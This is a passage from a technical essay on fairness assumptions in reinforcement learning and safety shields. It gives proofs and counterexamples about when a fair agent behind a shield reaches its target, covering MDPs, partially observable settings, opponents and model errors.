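Learning theorists make a similar-looking demand for a different purpose. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, keeps a table with one number for each state-action pair. The number estimates how much reward the agent will collect if it takes that action in that state and acts as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. After each step, the algorithm corrects only the entry for the pair it has just tried. If it stops trying a pair, any error left in that entry can last forever.

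The usual theorem that the estimates converge to the true values therefore assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this condition alongside bounded rewards and correction sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. The correction sizes must add up to infinity, so that the algorithm can overcome any initial error, but their squares must have a finite sum, so that random noise dies out. In temporal logic, the exploration requirement is GF (s ∧ a) for every state s and action a, without the condition "if the agent visits s infinitely often".

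Every agent that meets this demand is fair, but not every fair agent meets it. The coin-tossing agent, for example, attempts to leave the room twice on average and then stays at the target for good, so its estimate for go is based on only a few attempts. Similarly, an agent locked in the closet is fair as long as it waits, since waiting is the only action there, but it never tries anything in the room again.

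Additional assumptions about the environment can close this gap. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, study agents whose choices become greedy in the limit, meaning that they increasingly take whichever action has the highest estimate. They also require each action to occur "infinitely often in every state that is visited infinitely often". This is the definition of a fair agent, two decades before Junges and colleagues used it for shields. Singh and colleagues combine it with the assumption that every state can be reached from every other. There are finitely many states, so the agent visits at least one of them infinitely often. By fairness it takes every action there infinitely often, so with probability one it also visits every possible next state infinitely often. Repeating the argument covers all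 the states, and the conditional demand becomes the unconditional one. (Much the same reasoning, applied to the paths in a productive region, shows that a fair agent behind a shield reaches its target.)

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, close the gap in a different way. Their version of Q-learning estimates the probability of reaching a target instead of a reward. They exclude any region outside the final states where the agent could remain forever, so each attempt ends in a final state with probability one, whatever the agent does, and the next begins from the start. The room violates this condition because of its wait action. Chang and Bansal note that a standard construction removes such regions by merging each into a single state, which in the room amounts to deleting wait. Fairness is then no longer needed for an attempt to end, but the proof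 that the estimates converge to the correct values still requires the agent to try every state-action pair infinitely often.

Good performance does not always require infinite exploration. Singh and colleagues observe that Q-learning with purely greedy choices is not guaranteed to converge to the best policy, because the agent may never explore enough. Yet they note that greedy learners had produced the best backgammon program of the time and strong systems for controlling elevators. An agent can also reach its target without learning anything, as the coin-tossing agent does.

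### Fairness in Ameloot's learning algorithms

Ameloot and Van den Bussche made the connection to concurrency explicit in 2015. They observed that the assumption of infinitely many visits in convergence proofs is a fairness condition of the kind Francez had studied for programs. They deliberately kept their own algorithm simple. The agent stores one action for each state and records which states it has visited since its last reward. If it returns to one of those states, it has gone in a circle, so it replaces that state's action with an arbitrary new one.

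Their fairness condition applies to *configurations*, each consisting of the current state, all the stored actions and the set of remembered states. If a configuration occurs infinitely often before a reward, every available combination of action and outcome must follow it infinitely often. The condition constrains the agent and the environment jointly, but the only action available to the agent is the stored one, unless the agent has returned to a remembered state.

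Ameloot and Van den Bussche prove that if a task is *reducible*, every fair run eventually settles on fixed actions that always lead to a reward. A task is reducible if its states can be arranged in layers around the goal so that every state has an action that is certain to lead to a layer closer in. The original room is not reducible, because going may leave the agent where it was. Once settled, the agent starts again infinitely often but takes only one action in each state it visits on its way to the reward. If we count across all these attempts, it is unfair by Carr and colleagues' definition wherever it has other allowed actions. It still reaches its goal every time, so fairness is sufficient but not necessary for reaching the goal.

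Ameloot's 2016 algorithm, A-learning, learns to avoid unpleasant signals rather than to reach a goal. The agent sees only certain features of each state, and at first it may take any action in response to any feature. Whenever an action leads to a signal, or to a state where no permitted action remains, the algorithm permanently forbids that action for every feature the agent saw when it took it. The remaining permissions work like a shield that the agent learns from experience. Ameloot lists five fairness assumptions that would ensure thorough exploration, concerning the choice of starting states, restarts from outside, the agent's actions, their outcomes and the signals. The agent controls only its choice of actions, and the assumption about that choice closely resembles the definition of a fair agent. If the same state and set of permissions recur infinitely often, the agent must take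 every permitted action there infinitely often.

A-learning converges without any of these assumptions. The algorithm starts with finitely many permissions and never restores one it has removed, so the set of permissions eventually stops shrinking on every run. From then on, an agent that still has a permitted action at the start never receives another signal. An unfair run may leave some dangerous permissions in place, but only because the agent never encounters the danger.

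## Why a fair agent behind a shield reaches its target

Junges and colleagues connect fairness to arrival in a single theorem, which Carr and colleagues repeat in nearly the same words: behind a shield for a reach-avoid specification, every fair policy that takes only allowed actions satisfies the specification. Both papers state it for agents that see only part of their surroundings. For an agent that sees its state, in an MDP with finitely many states, the theorem has a short proof. That proof needs two assumptions about the shield, and neither paper writes down the second:

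- No allowed action can lead to a bad state.
- From every state that the agent can get to by allowed actions, some path of allowed actions leads to the target.

Then every agent that is fair with probability one reaches a bad state with probability 0 and the target with probability 1.

The avoid half follows at once from the first assumption. The reach half takes five steps.

### The five steps

Call a state *recurring* in a run if the agent visits it infinitely often in that run.

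1. Every run has a recurring state. A run is infinite and the MDP has finitely many states, so the agent cannot visit each of them only finitely often.
2. In every recurring state, the agent takes every allowed action infinitely often. This is the definition of fairness.
3. If the agent takes an action in a state infinitely often, every possible outcome of that action there follows infinitely often.
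4. So no allowed action can lead from a recurring state to a state that is not recurring. The set of recurring states is closed under allowed actions.
5. Take any recurring state and a path of allowed actions from it to the target. By step 4, the next state on the path is recurring, and so is the one after it, and so on up to the target. The agent therefore visits the target.

Steps 2 and 3 can fail on some runs, but those runs have total probability zero. The other steps hold on every run.

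In the original room, where the shield allows wait and go, the recurring state must be the room or the target. Suppose it is the room. Fairness then implies that the agent chooses go infinitely often, and step 3 implies that it succeeds infinitely often. But the agent never returns after succeeding once, so the room cannot be recurring. Runs on which the agent stays in the room forever are therefore among the exceptions to steps 2 and 3, which have total probability zero.

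The path in this example has only one action, so step 5 is almost trivial. Suppose instead that the room is entered from a hall, where the agent can either wait or enter the room. If the hall is recurring, a fair agent enters the room infinitely often, so the room is recurring and the argument continues as before. A longer path only requires more repetitions of step 4.

### The conditional Borel–Cantelli lemma

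The argument about outcomes uses probability only in step 3. The earlier argument that random outcomes are fair multiplied the probabilities of repeated failures. A learning agent's earlier results may affect whether and when it tries again, so we have to be careful about what counts as an attempt. The second Borel–Cantelli lemma, the best-known result about infinitely many chances, requires independent events. If their probabilities sum to infinity, then almost surely infinitely many of them occur.

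Paul Lévy's generalisation, often called the conditional Borel–Cantelli lemma, drops independence. At each step n, let pₙ be the probability that the event occurs at the next step, given everything that has happened so far. The numbers pₙ are themselves random, since they depend on the history. With probability one,

the event occurs infinitely often if and only if p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … = ∞.

*A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib* (2022) contains a computer-checked proof whose central idea can be explained as a bet. Before every step, a gambler pays pₙ for a ticket that is worth 1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. The price is fair, so on average the gambler neither gains nor loses. The gambler's balance, which probabilists call a martingale, is the number of events so far minus the sum of the prices. If the prices added up to infinity but the event stopped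 occurring, the balance would fall without bound. In a fair game with bounded stakes, this has probability zero. The same reasoning, with the signs reversed, rules out infinitely many events at a finite total price.

For the direction that step 3 needs, there is a more elementary argument, which *Recurrence and transience of Rademacher series* (2022) uses to prove a variant of the lemma. Suppose that, whatever has happened before, the event has a probability of at least αₙ at step n. Then the probability that it fails to occur at every step from k to m is at most

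(1−αₖ)(1−αₖ₊₁)…(1−αₘ).

This product tends to zero as m grows if the αₙ add up to infinity.

A rusting door shows why the sum matters. Suppose the nth attempt to open it succeeds with probability 1/(n+1). These probabilities add up to infinity. The probability that the first N attempts all fail is 1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 · … · N/(N+1) = 1/(N+1), which tends to 0 as N grows, so the door eventually opens with probability 1. If the nth attempt instead succeeds with probability 1/(n+1)², the sum is finite, and an agent that keeps trying forever has a 1/2 probability of never opening the door.

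In an MDP, unlike in the rusting door example, the probability of each outcome is fixed. Suppose action a in state s has a possible outcome with probability p. Given the history up to and including the agent's choice, the probability that the agent takes a in s and this outcome follows is p if the agent has just taken a in s, and 0 otherwise. The sum in the lemma is therefore p times the number of times the agent takes a in s. If the agent does this infinitely often, the sum is infinite and the outcome occurs infinitely often, which proves step 3. Nazeri and colleagues apply the lemma in the same way to systems with random disturbances, and their theorem explicitly covers strategies that are random or depend on the history.

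The calculation requires that the agent choose its action before the random outcome is settled. Suppose the agent could hear whether the latch was stuck, and went only when it was. It would go infinitely often and never leave. A correct model for such an agent has two states, "latch stuck" and "latch free". In this model the agent is unfair, because it never goes when the latch is free.

One can also replace step 3 with the assumption that the environment is state-action fair, which is exactly the claim in step 3 made about a single run. The other steps then hold without any probabilities. This is consistent with the earlier example of an agent that uses a door in l only if it was also in l two steps before. On one state-action-fair run, that agent never reaches the target, but it also visits l infinitely often without ever using the door, so it is unfair. For a fair agent, random outcomes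 and state-action fairness lead to the same guarantee, even if the agent has memory.

### The published proof sketch

Junges and colleagues instead base their argument on the Markov chain that a policy induces. A Markov chain is an MDP without choices, so each state has one fixed probability distribution over the next state. A fixed policy without memory turns the MDP into a Markov chain on the same states. The coin-tossing agent's chain moves from the room to the target with probability 1/4 and otherwise stays in the room.

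A set of states in a chain is *strongly connected* if the chain can get from each of them to every other. A *strongly connected component* is a strongly connected set that is not contained in a larger one. It is a *bottom* strongly connected component if the chain cannot leave it. In the coin-tossing agent's chain, the target is the only bottom component, because the chain can leave the room. In the chain of the agent that always waits, the room is a bottom component too.

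A finite chain almost surely enters a bottom component and then visits every state in that component infinitely often. *The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL* (2018) calls this a classical result. Junges and colleagues use it in a proof sketch by contradiction. If an admissible policy missed the target with positive probability, its chain would have a bottom component without the target. Since the region is productive, a path leads from any situation in this component to the target. But the chain cannot leave the component, so the target must belong to it.

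Establishing the path requires fairness, although the sketch omits this assumption. A productive region guarantees a path of actions that the agent could take, but the chain contains this path only if the policy gives each action on it a positive probability. For a fair policy without memory, this holds in every state of a bottom component, because the agent visits these states infinitely often and an action with probability zero would almost surely never occur.

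In *Interactive verification of Markov chains*, Hölzl and Nipkow (2012) had earlier given a computer-checked proof of the corresponding result for finite chains, and their proof is closer to the five steps. They first show that on almost every run, a chain that visits a state infinitely often also makes each possible transition from it infinitely often. They then derive that a chain almost surely reaches a target, staying inside a given region until it does, if it cannot leave the region before arriving and every state it can get to has a path to the target.

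Memory complicates the argument about bottom components. If the agent has finitely many memory states, one can still build a finite chain whose states are pairs of an MDP state and a memory state, as *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) describes. But the path from the productive region may not exist in this chain. Suppose an agent always waits once after it enters the room from the hall, and from then on alternates between going and waiting. The region contains the path "enter, go", but the agent never takes these two actions in a row. It still reaches the target by "enter, wait, go". The five steps still apply because they follow the path one action at a time and require only that the agent take each action on it at some time, which this agent does.

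### Agents that keep changing their policy

A learning agent may have infinitely many memory states, because its estimates can take infinitely many values and its counters can grow without limit. Junges and colleagues allow for this by defining the induced chain on histories, so that each state is a complete record of the run so far. Histories only get longer, so this chain never returns to a state it has left. It therefore has no bottom strongly connected component, and the proof sketch's claim that every induced chain almost surely reaches one is false.

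*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) also states the result for every Markov chain, although its definition allows infinitely many states. The chain that moves from 0 to 1 to 2 and so on forever is a counterexample. A related theorem, which Katoen calls the fairness theorem in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, does hold for infinite chains. It states that if a chain visits a state infinitely often, it almost surely also visits every state reachable from there infinitely often. The theorem doesn't help when the states are histories, because no history ever recurs.

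The five steps avoid the difficulty because they count visits to the MDP's finitely many states. None of them uses a fixed policy. Step 1 depends on the number of states, step 3 on the environment's probabilities, and steps 4 and 5 on the graph. Step 2 uses fairness, which is a condition on the actions in the run, not on the rule that produced them. The proof therefore holds even if the agent changes its preferences after every action. The shield, however, must eventually stop changing, because steps 2 and 5 must use the same set of allowed actions.

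Verification researchers have a standard theorem that packs most of this argument into one statement. An *end component* of an MDP is a set of states together with at least one action for each of them, such that

- none of these actions can lead out of the set, and
- the agent can get from any state in the set to any other by these actions.

The room together with wait is an end component, but adding go means it no longer is one, because go can lead to the target. De Alfaro proved in 1997 that, under any policy, the recurring states and the actions the agent takes infinitely often in them almost surely form an end component. *Probabilistic Systems with LimSup and LimInf Objectives* (2008) states that this holds whether or not the policy has memory. For a fair agent, this end component must include every allowed action in each of its states, which rules out the room with wait alone and leaves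 only the target.

*Revelations* (2024) also states the second half of the theorem, which is that for every end component, some policy stays in it forever with probability one. So if the shield allows a reachable end component that doesn't contain the target, some agent will fail to reach the target with positive probability. If the shield allows no such component, every agent behind it reaches the target almost surely, so fairness matters only in the first case.

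When the policy changes, the whole learning process has to be fair. Carr and colleagues describe training as a sequence of policies and require each of them to satisfy the specification. This is not enough if the agent moves from one policy to the next before it reaches its target. Suppose policy number n chooses go with probability 1/(n+1)² at every step and otherwise waits. An agent that kept to any one of these policies would be fair and would leave the room almost surely. But if the agent uses each policy for only one step, it is no longer fair. By the calculation for the rusting door, it has a probability of 1/2 of never trying to leave. Since some attempts also fail, it stays in the room forever with a probability of about 0.72.

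### A shield that allows too little

The published theorem is false without the assumption that the shield keeps a path to the target open. Both papers restrict which actions a shield may allow, but neither requires it to allow any particular action. In Junges and colleagues' definition, every outcome of an allowed action must lie in the productive winning region. In Carr and colleagues' definition, an action allowed in a winning situation must lead only to winning situations.

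A shield that permits only wait in the room qualifies because the room belongs to the winning region and waiting leads back to the room. Every agent behind this shield always waits, so it is fair but never reaches the target. The first four steps of the proof still hold, with the room as the only recurring state. Step 5 fails because the path to the target uses go, which the shield blocks. The published sketch fails at the same point because the region is productive, but the shield can block the agent from taking the path through it.

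The theorem holds if we require the shield to allow every action that is certain to keep the agent inside a productive region, because the agent can then take every path that makes the region productive. This is almost certainly the intended condition in both papers. Junges and colleagues describe their shield as blocking the actions that may lead out of the winning region, and stress that it does not restrict the agent needlessly. But the requirement is stronger than necessary. A shield that allows only *go* in the room blocks a safe action and still guarantees that the agent reaches its target.

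The path assumption cannot be weakened if the guarantee is to cover all fair agents. Suppose allowed actions can lead the agent to a state with no allowed path to the target. An agent that chooses at random among all its allowed actions is fair, and it reaches this state with positive probability, after which it can never reach the target.

The problem could arise in practice when engineers combine filters. Suppose someone adds a rule to the room's shield that blocks noisy actions, and the action *go* is noisy. The combined filter still meets both published definitions, since it only removes actions, but it leaves the agent no action except *wait*. Anyone who tightens a shield therefore has to check that it still allows a path to the target.

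A shield can also be too strict because its region is too small. In the hall example, suppose the region contains the hall and the target but not the room. Both states are winning, but a shield that keeps the agent inside this region has to block the entrance to the room. The agent can then only wait in the hall, so the region is not productive. This matters for methods that build the winning region gradually and may stop early, such as the main algorithm of Junges and colleagues. They prove that their method produces a productive region at every iteration, so stopping early gives the agent less freedom but still guarantees that a fair agent reaches its target. In one benchmark, where a robot collects rocks, the region contained about 44,000 situations when it first covered the robot's starting point and about 350,000 when the algorithm finished.

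### Dead ends, deadlocks and pure safety

A shield that only avoids bad states may also violate the path assumption, because it allows too much. It lets the agent into the closet that locks behind it, since nothing bad can happen inside, but the agent can then no longer reach its target.

A fair agent can still lock itself in the closet. Suppose it can wait, go or enter the closet, and chooses each with probability 1/3. At each step it reaches the target with probability 1/6 and locks itself in with probability 1/3, so it reaches the target only a third of the time. An agent that always goes is also fair, in the probabilistic sense, and it reaches the target almost surely. Behind this shield, fairness no longer determines whether the agent reaches the target. If anything, fairness adds risk, because an agent with no unfair runs cannot stay in the room forever without trying the closet.

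Carr and colleagues give a different warning, that a shield for an avoid specification may block every action and create a deadlock. For example, every action on a ledge might end in a fall into the pit. A filter that checks only the next state would let the agent onto the ledge, because the ledge itself is not a bad state, and would then have to block every action. The backward computation of a shield adds the ledge to the unsafe set, so the shield blocks the step that leads to it.

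Deadlock-freedom is enough for pure safety, which can be proved by induction over the steps of the run. The agent starts inside a deadlock-free region that contains no bad states. In every state of the region it has an allowed action, and every outcome of every allowed action is also in the region. So the agent is still inside after any number of steps. Junges and colleagues therefore drop the fairness assumption when the specification is only to avoid bad states.

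This induction holds on every run, not just with probability one, and requires no assumption about how the agent chooses. An agent that tries to jump into the pit at every opportunity is as safe behind the shield as one that always waits. The induction also holds behind the shield that allows only wait, and for an agent locked in the closet.

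## When the agent cannot see the state

The five-step proof assumes that the agent sees which state it is in. Junges et al. and Carr et al. state their theorem for a harder setting, where the agent receives only an observation, such as "wall to the north", and several states can produce the same one. The standard model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which consists of an MDP, a finite set of observations, and a fixed probability of each observation in each state. A policy may depend on past observations and actions, but not on the hidden states.

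Even simple tasks can require memory in this setting. Junges and colleagues give the example of a small maze in which three cells look alike. The target lies south of the middle cell, and traps lie south of the other two. An agent that could be in either outer cell has to go north, and when it later arrives in the middle cell it has to go south. It sees the same thing in both places, so no rule that reacts only to the present observation can choose correctly in both.

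### Belief supports

An agent that knows all the probabilities can compute its *belief*, which is the probability of each state given everything it has observed and done. The *belief support* is the set of states to which the belief gives a positive probability, in other words the states the agent could be in. If the support is B and the agent takes action a and then observes z, the new support is

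B′ = { s′ : action a can lead from some state in B to s′, and s′ can produce z }.

*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* notes that this update needs only the transition graph, which shows which outcomes and observations are possible but not how probable they are.

A version of the classic tiger problem in *Revelations* shows how beliefs and supports differ. The agent faces two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and can either open a door or listen. Listening yields a hint towards the correct side with probability 0.8, a hint towards the wrong side with probability 0.15, and an unmistakable sound from the correct side with probability 0.05. If the agent starts with even odds and hears three hints of "left", it should believe with probability 0.993 that the tiger is on the left. But the support still contains both states, because a tiger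 on the right could have produced the same hints, and only the unmistakable sound would reduce it to one.

For a reach-avoid specification, only the support of the belief matters. A policy's probability of reaching the target from a belief is the average of its probabilities from the states in the support, weighted by the belief. Since none of these probabilities can exceed 1, their average is 1 only if every one of them is 1. Similarly, the probability of reaching a bad state is 0 only if it is 0 from every state in the support. So a policy that wins from one belief also wins from every belief with the same support, and we can call the support itself winning.

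The same policy has to win from every state in the support. If the agent knows where the tiger is, it can open the other door. Otherwise, it can keep listening until it hears the unmistakable sound, which takes 20 attempts on average. Without that sound, no policy would satisfy the specification, because listening longer could make the risk as small as the agent liked but could not eliminate it.

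More complicated goals can depend on the exact belief. In another example from *Revelations*, an agent repeatedly enters one of two states that look alike, which we can call "early" and "late". At each step it may move from early to late without noticing, and after n steps there the probability that it is still in the early state is 1/2ⁿ. It may also fall back to the start, which it notices. The goal is to leave from the late state infinitely often and from the early state only finitely often. The agent achieves this almost surely by staying for n steps in round n before it leaves, because the probabilities of a mistake, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, have a finite sum. A policy based only on the support can't do this, since the support doesn't change after the first step.

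### Computing the winning region

To compute the winning region we have to consider pairs, each consisting of a hidden state and a support that contains it. Assume that the agent notices when it reaches the target. The procedure resembles the one for visible states:

1. Discard every support that contains a bad state.
2. In each remaining support, allow an action only if every support it can lead to also remains.
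3. Discard every support that contains a state from which no path of allowed actions leads to the target.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The procedure works because of two results in *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014). First, a winning policy never takes an action that could lead out of the winning region, so the procedure never discards a winning support. Second, an agent that chooses uniformly at random among the allowed actions almost surely reaches the target from every support that remains.

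Dropping the hidden states and treating the supports as the states of an ordinary MDP can lead to the wrong conclusion that the agent almost surely reaches the target. Junges and colleagues present this MDP as an equivalent form of the problem, but *Revelations* has a counterexample with a single action. In a similar example, the agent is in one of two rooms that look alike, and its only action opens the door half the time in the first room and never in the second. Until the door opens, the support contains both rooms. In the MDP of supports, each attempt leads to the target with positive probability, so the agent almost surely gets out, even though an agent in the second room never does.

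A region is therefore productive in the required sense only if every hidden state in every support has a path to the target. The published definition requires only a path from each support, but the main algorithm of Junges and colleagues meets the stronger condition because it assigns each hidden state a rank and requires some possible next state to have a lower rank.

The drawback is that the number of supports can grow exponentially with the number of states. One benchmark grid from Junges and colleagues has only 65 states but about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ supports. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) computes the winning region in time quadratic in the size of a model that is exponentially larger than the original. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) also gives an exponential upper bound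 on the time needed to decide whether a winning policy exists. This decision problem is complete for exponential time, so every algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

### A fair agent that misses its target

Junges and colleagues call an agent fair if it keeps taking every action in each belief support that recurs. Carr and colleagues write only "state", but they probably mean the belief support, because their shield assigns allowed actions to supports. This fairness condition is too weak to guarantee arrival.

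Consider two hidden states, p and q, that look alike. The agent starts in each with probability 1/2 and has two actions:

| Action | From p | From q |
|---|---|---|
| wait | to q | to p |
| push | to the target with probability 1/2, otherwise to q | to p |

The agent notices when it reaches the target. Until then its support is always {p, q}, because waiting and a failed push both move the agent from p to q or from q to p. There are no bad states, and both p and q have a path to the target, so the shield allows both actions. An agent that always pushes reaches the target almost surely, after 3.5 steps on average.

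Now take an agent that waits and pushes in turn, beginning with a wait. It takes both actions infinitely often for as long as its support is {p, q}, so it is fair by the published definition. Its success depends on where it starts:

- If it starts in q, waiting takes it to p, where it pushes. If the push fails, it is in q again and the cycle repeats. It almost surely reaches the target.
- If it starts in p, waiting takes it to q, where it pushes and returns to p. It then repeats these two steps forever. Every push happens in q, where pushing never succeeds.

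The agent therefore reaches the target with probability 1/2. We would call the agent unfair if it could see the hidden state, because in the second case it visits p infinitely often and never pushes there. A fixed repeating pattern can satisfy a fairness condition that ignores part of the state, much as on the run l m r m of Aminof and colleagues.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) states the guarantee without any fairness condition, for every agent that stays within a productive winning region. An agent that always waits is a counterexample to that version.

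One might object that taking turns is an artificial rule. Carr and colleagues in fact define a policy as a function of the current belief, which excludes this agent, because its belief is the same at its first wait as at its first push. But a policy that depends only on the belief can fail in the same way. Suppose the agent starts in p with probability 0.6, and pushes whenever p seems less likely than q and otherwise waits. At first p seems more likely, so it waits. Now p has probability 0.4, so it pushes. A failed push is evidence that the agent was in q and is now in p, so it waits again. The agent ends up alternating as before:

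| Push | Probability of being in p just before it | Probability that it succeeds | Probability of not having arrived after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| second | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.700 |
| third | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.650 |
| fourth | 0.077 | 0.038 | 0.625 |
| limit | 0 | 0 | 0.600 |

(The two middle columns assume that the agent has not yet reached the target.) The agent reaches the target only if it starts in q, which has probability 0.4. Its beliefs are correct throughout, and it becomes increasingly certain that it is pushing in the wrong state. Judging fairness separately for each exact belief would not help either, because this agent never holds the same belief twice before it arrives, so the condition would never apply.

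It also doesn't help if the agent regularly learns exactly where it is. In the example with the early and late states, the agent repeatedly returns to a recognisable start. Suppose the target lies behind the exit from the early state. An agent that leaves as soon as it can has a 1/2 chance of reaching the target in every round, so it reaches it almost surely. An agent that stays for n steps in round n also stays and leaves infinitely often, so it can be fair by the published definition. But the probability that it never reaches the target is 1/2 · 3/4 · 7/8 · …, which is about 0.29.

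### Where the proof breaks

The first two of the five steps still hold if we replace states with supports. There are finitely many supports, so at least one recurs, and fairness implies that the agent takes every allowed action infinitely often in each recurring support.

The third step fails because it requires every possible outcome of an action to occur infinitely often if the agent takes the action infinitely often. This is true when each outcome has a fixed probability, but the probability of moving from one support to another depends on the hidden state. A push from {p, q} reaches the target with probability 1/2 if the agent is in p and 0 if it is in q. The alternating agent can therefore push infinitely often in {p, q} without ever reaching the target.

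The success probabilities in the table above shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, as with the rusting door, so the conditional Borel–Cantelli lemma does not guarantee infinitely many successes. Step 4 then fails as well, because the set of recurring supports need not be closed under allowed actions, and a path that leads out of it may never occur.

The published proof sketch has the same gap. The alternating agent has finite memory, so we can describe its behaviour by a finite Markov chain whose states record the hidden state and the next action. The pairs "p, about to wait" and "q, about to push" form a bottom component that does not contain the target. According to the sketch, the target must belong to this component because a path leads to it from the support {p, q}. But that path begins with a push in p, which never happens in the component.

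### Judging fairness on pairs

One repair is to apply the definition to pairs of a hidden state and a support. An agent is *pair-fair* if it takes every allowed action infinitely often at each pair that occurs infinitely often. Assume again that no allowed action can lead to a bad state, and that from every pair the agent can reach, some path of allowed actions leads to the target. Then an agent that is pair-fair with probability one reaches the target with probability one.

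The pairs (s, B) of a state s and a support B are the states of an ordinary finite MDP. Action a leads from (s, B) to a next state s′ and an observation z with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the update rule then determines the next support. Each outcome of an action at a pair therefore has a fixed probability, so step 3 holds again, and the other four steps apply with pairs in place of states.

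Pair-fairness also covers agents that make no random choices. For example, an agent that repeats "wait, push, push" reaches the target almost surely. Unless the agent has already arrived, at least one push in each round happens in p, so each round succeeds with probability at least 1/2. But pair-fairness is hard for an engineer to ensure, because the agent cannot see the state, so it cannot count how often it has tried each action there. The engineer has to derive pair-fairness from the model or from how the agent chooses actions.

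### Fresh random choices

The other repair requires the agent to give every allowed action a probability of at least some fixed ε > 0, whatever it has observed and done, and to make each choice with fresh randomness. Under the same two assumptions about the shield, the agent then reaches the target almost surely.

For the proof, choose a shortest path of allowed actions to the target from every pair the agent can get to. Let N be the length of the longest of these paths, and let δ be the smallest positive probability with which any action leads to a particular next state and observation. At each step of a path, the agent picks the right action with probability at least ε, and the environment responds in the right way with probability at least δ. So from any pair, and after any history, the agent reaches the target within N steps with probability at least (εδ)ᴺ. The probability that it has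 still not arrived after kN steps is at most

(1 − (εδ)ᴺ)ᵏ,

which tends to zero as k grows. Chatterjee and colleagues prove the special case of uniform random choices by a similar argument about pairs.

The agent has to make a new random choice at every step. Suppose it instead tosses a single coin at the start to decide whether to wait or push first, then alternates between the two. To someone who doesn't know the result of the toss, each action has probability 1/2 at every step, but the agent still misses the target half the time.

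Positive probabilities are also not enough. Suppose that at each step n, the alternating agent independently departs from its pattern with probability 1/(n+1)². Both actions then have a positive probability at every step, and the agent almost surely takes both infinitely often. But with probability 1/2 it never departs from its pattern, and then it misses the target with probability 1/2. So it fails with probability at least 1/4. This cannot happen if the probabilities depend only on the support, because there are finitely many supports and hence a smallest positive probability.

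An agent that randomises over all its actions, which Junges and colleagues give as an example of a fair agent, is therefore unaffected as long as the probability of each action stays above some fixed positive bound. In the example with p and q, an agent that tosses a fresh coin at every step reaches the target almost surely, after 7.5 steps on average.

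## Opponents, wrong models and infinite or continuous spaces

The five-step proof assumes that chance decides the outcome of each action, that the engineers who compute the shield know which outcomes are possible, and that there are finitely many states and actions. A fair agent can miss its target if any of these assumptions is false.

### Opponents

Suppose a guard at the door of the room decides whether each attempt to go succeeds. An agent that alternates between waiting and trying to go is fair on every run, but if the guard always refuses, the agent tries infinitely often and never leaves. Step 3 fails because nothing makes the guard choose each possible outcome infinitely often. Another learning agent that habitually blocks the door would have the same effect, even if it isn't hostile. But a guard who must let each attempt succeed with probability at least 0.01, whatever has happened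 before, cannot hold a fair agent forever, because these probabilities add up to infinity over infinitely many attempts.

Engineers can allow for such a guard when they compute the winning region. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) derive two versions of the problem from the same MDP. In one, an opponent picks each outcome and the agent has to win on every run. In the other, chance picks the outcomes and the agent has to win with probability one. Both versions need only the list of possible outcomes, not their probabilities. For the original room, the winning region contains the room and the target if chance picks the outcomes, but only the target if an opponent does, because no safe action is certain to get the agent out.

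A fair agent does reach its target if the engineers compute the region against an opponent. Suppose the agent can always enter the room from a hall, and can always climb a ladder from the room to the target. In the room it can also wait or try to go, but the guard may respond to an attempt to go by pushing it back into the hall. A state's distance is the fewest steps within which the agent can force its way to the target, so the target has distance 0, the room 1 and the hall 2. A state has distance at most k if some allowed action leads only to states with distance at most k−1, whatever the opponent does. Every state in the region has a finite distance as long as the shield allows these actions.

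In any fair run, let s be the recurring state with the smallest distance. If this distance were greater than 0, the agent would take the forcing action in s infinitely often, and each time it would enter a state with a smaller distance. There are finitely many states, so one of these closer states would also recur, which contradicts the choice of s. The distance of s is therefore 0, and the agent has reached the target. The guard can push the agent back into the hall many times, but the agent eventually climbs. This argument uses no probabilities, so an agent with no unfair runs reaches the target surely, not just almost surely.

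Since the argument uses only the forcing actions, a condition weaker than fairness is enough. In *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023) work backwards from the target in layers and collect the moves that lead one layer closer. They call such a collection a *live group*. If the agent is infinitely often in a state where one of these moves starts, it must take some move from the group infinitely often. In their example, an agent at a can move to b, c or d, and its goal is to visit c or d infinitely often. From b, an opponent can always send it back to a, so the live group contains only the moves to c and d. Every fair agent satisfies this condition, but so does an unfair agent that always chooses c.

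Whether an agent is fair can also depend on its opponent. Suppose an agent takes action a on odd steps and action b on even steps, while something else decides which of two rooms it enters next. If a coin decides, the agent almost surely takes both actions infinitely often in each room, so it is fair. An opponent can instead make it alternate between the rooms, so that it always takes a in one and b in the other. *Playing Against Fair Adversaries in Stochastic Games with Total Rewards* (2021) therefore calls a player's strategy fair only if its runs are fair with probability one against every strategy of the other player. This agent fails that test, but it would pass if it kept a separate step count for each room.

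### Errors in the model

A shield is only as reliable as the model behind it. Carr and colleagues prove two theorems about shields computed from an imperfect model, which differ in how the model's list of possible transitions compares with the true list:

- If the two lists are identical, a reach-avoid shield for the model is also a reach-avoid shield for the real environment, however wrong the model's probabilities are.
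- If the model lists every true transition and perhaps some that never happen, a shield for an avoid specification is still correct.

(The sentence that introduces the second theorem in Carr and colleagues has the inclusion the wrong way round, but their formal definition is correct.) The room shows what each kind of error can do:

| Error in the model | Can the agent enter a bad state? | Can a fair agent miss the target? |
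|---|---|---|
| Go succeeds with probability 1/1000, but the model gives 1/2 | no | no |
| Someone has bricked up the door, but the model still lists success as an outcome of go | no | yes |
| Go sometimes ends in the pit, but the model omits this | yes | yes |

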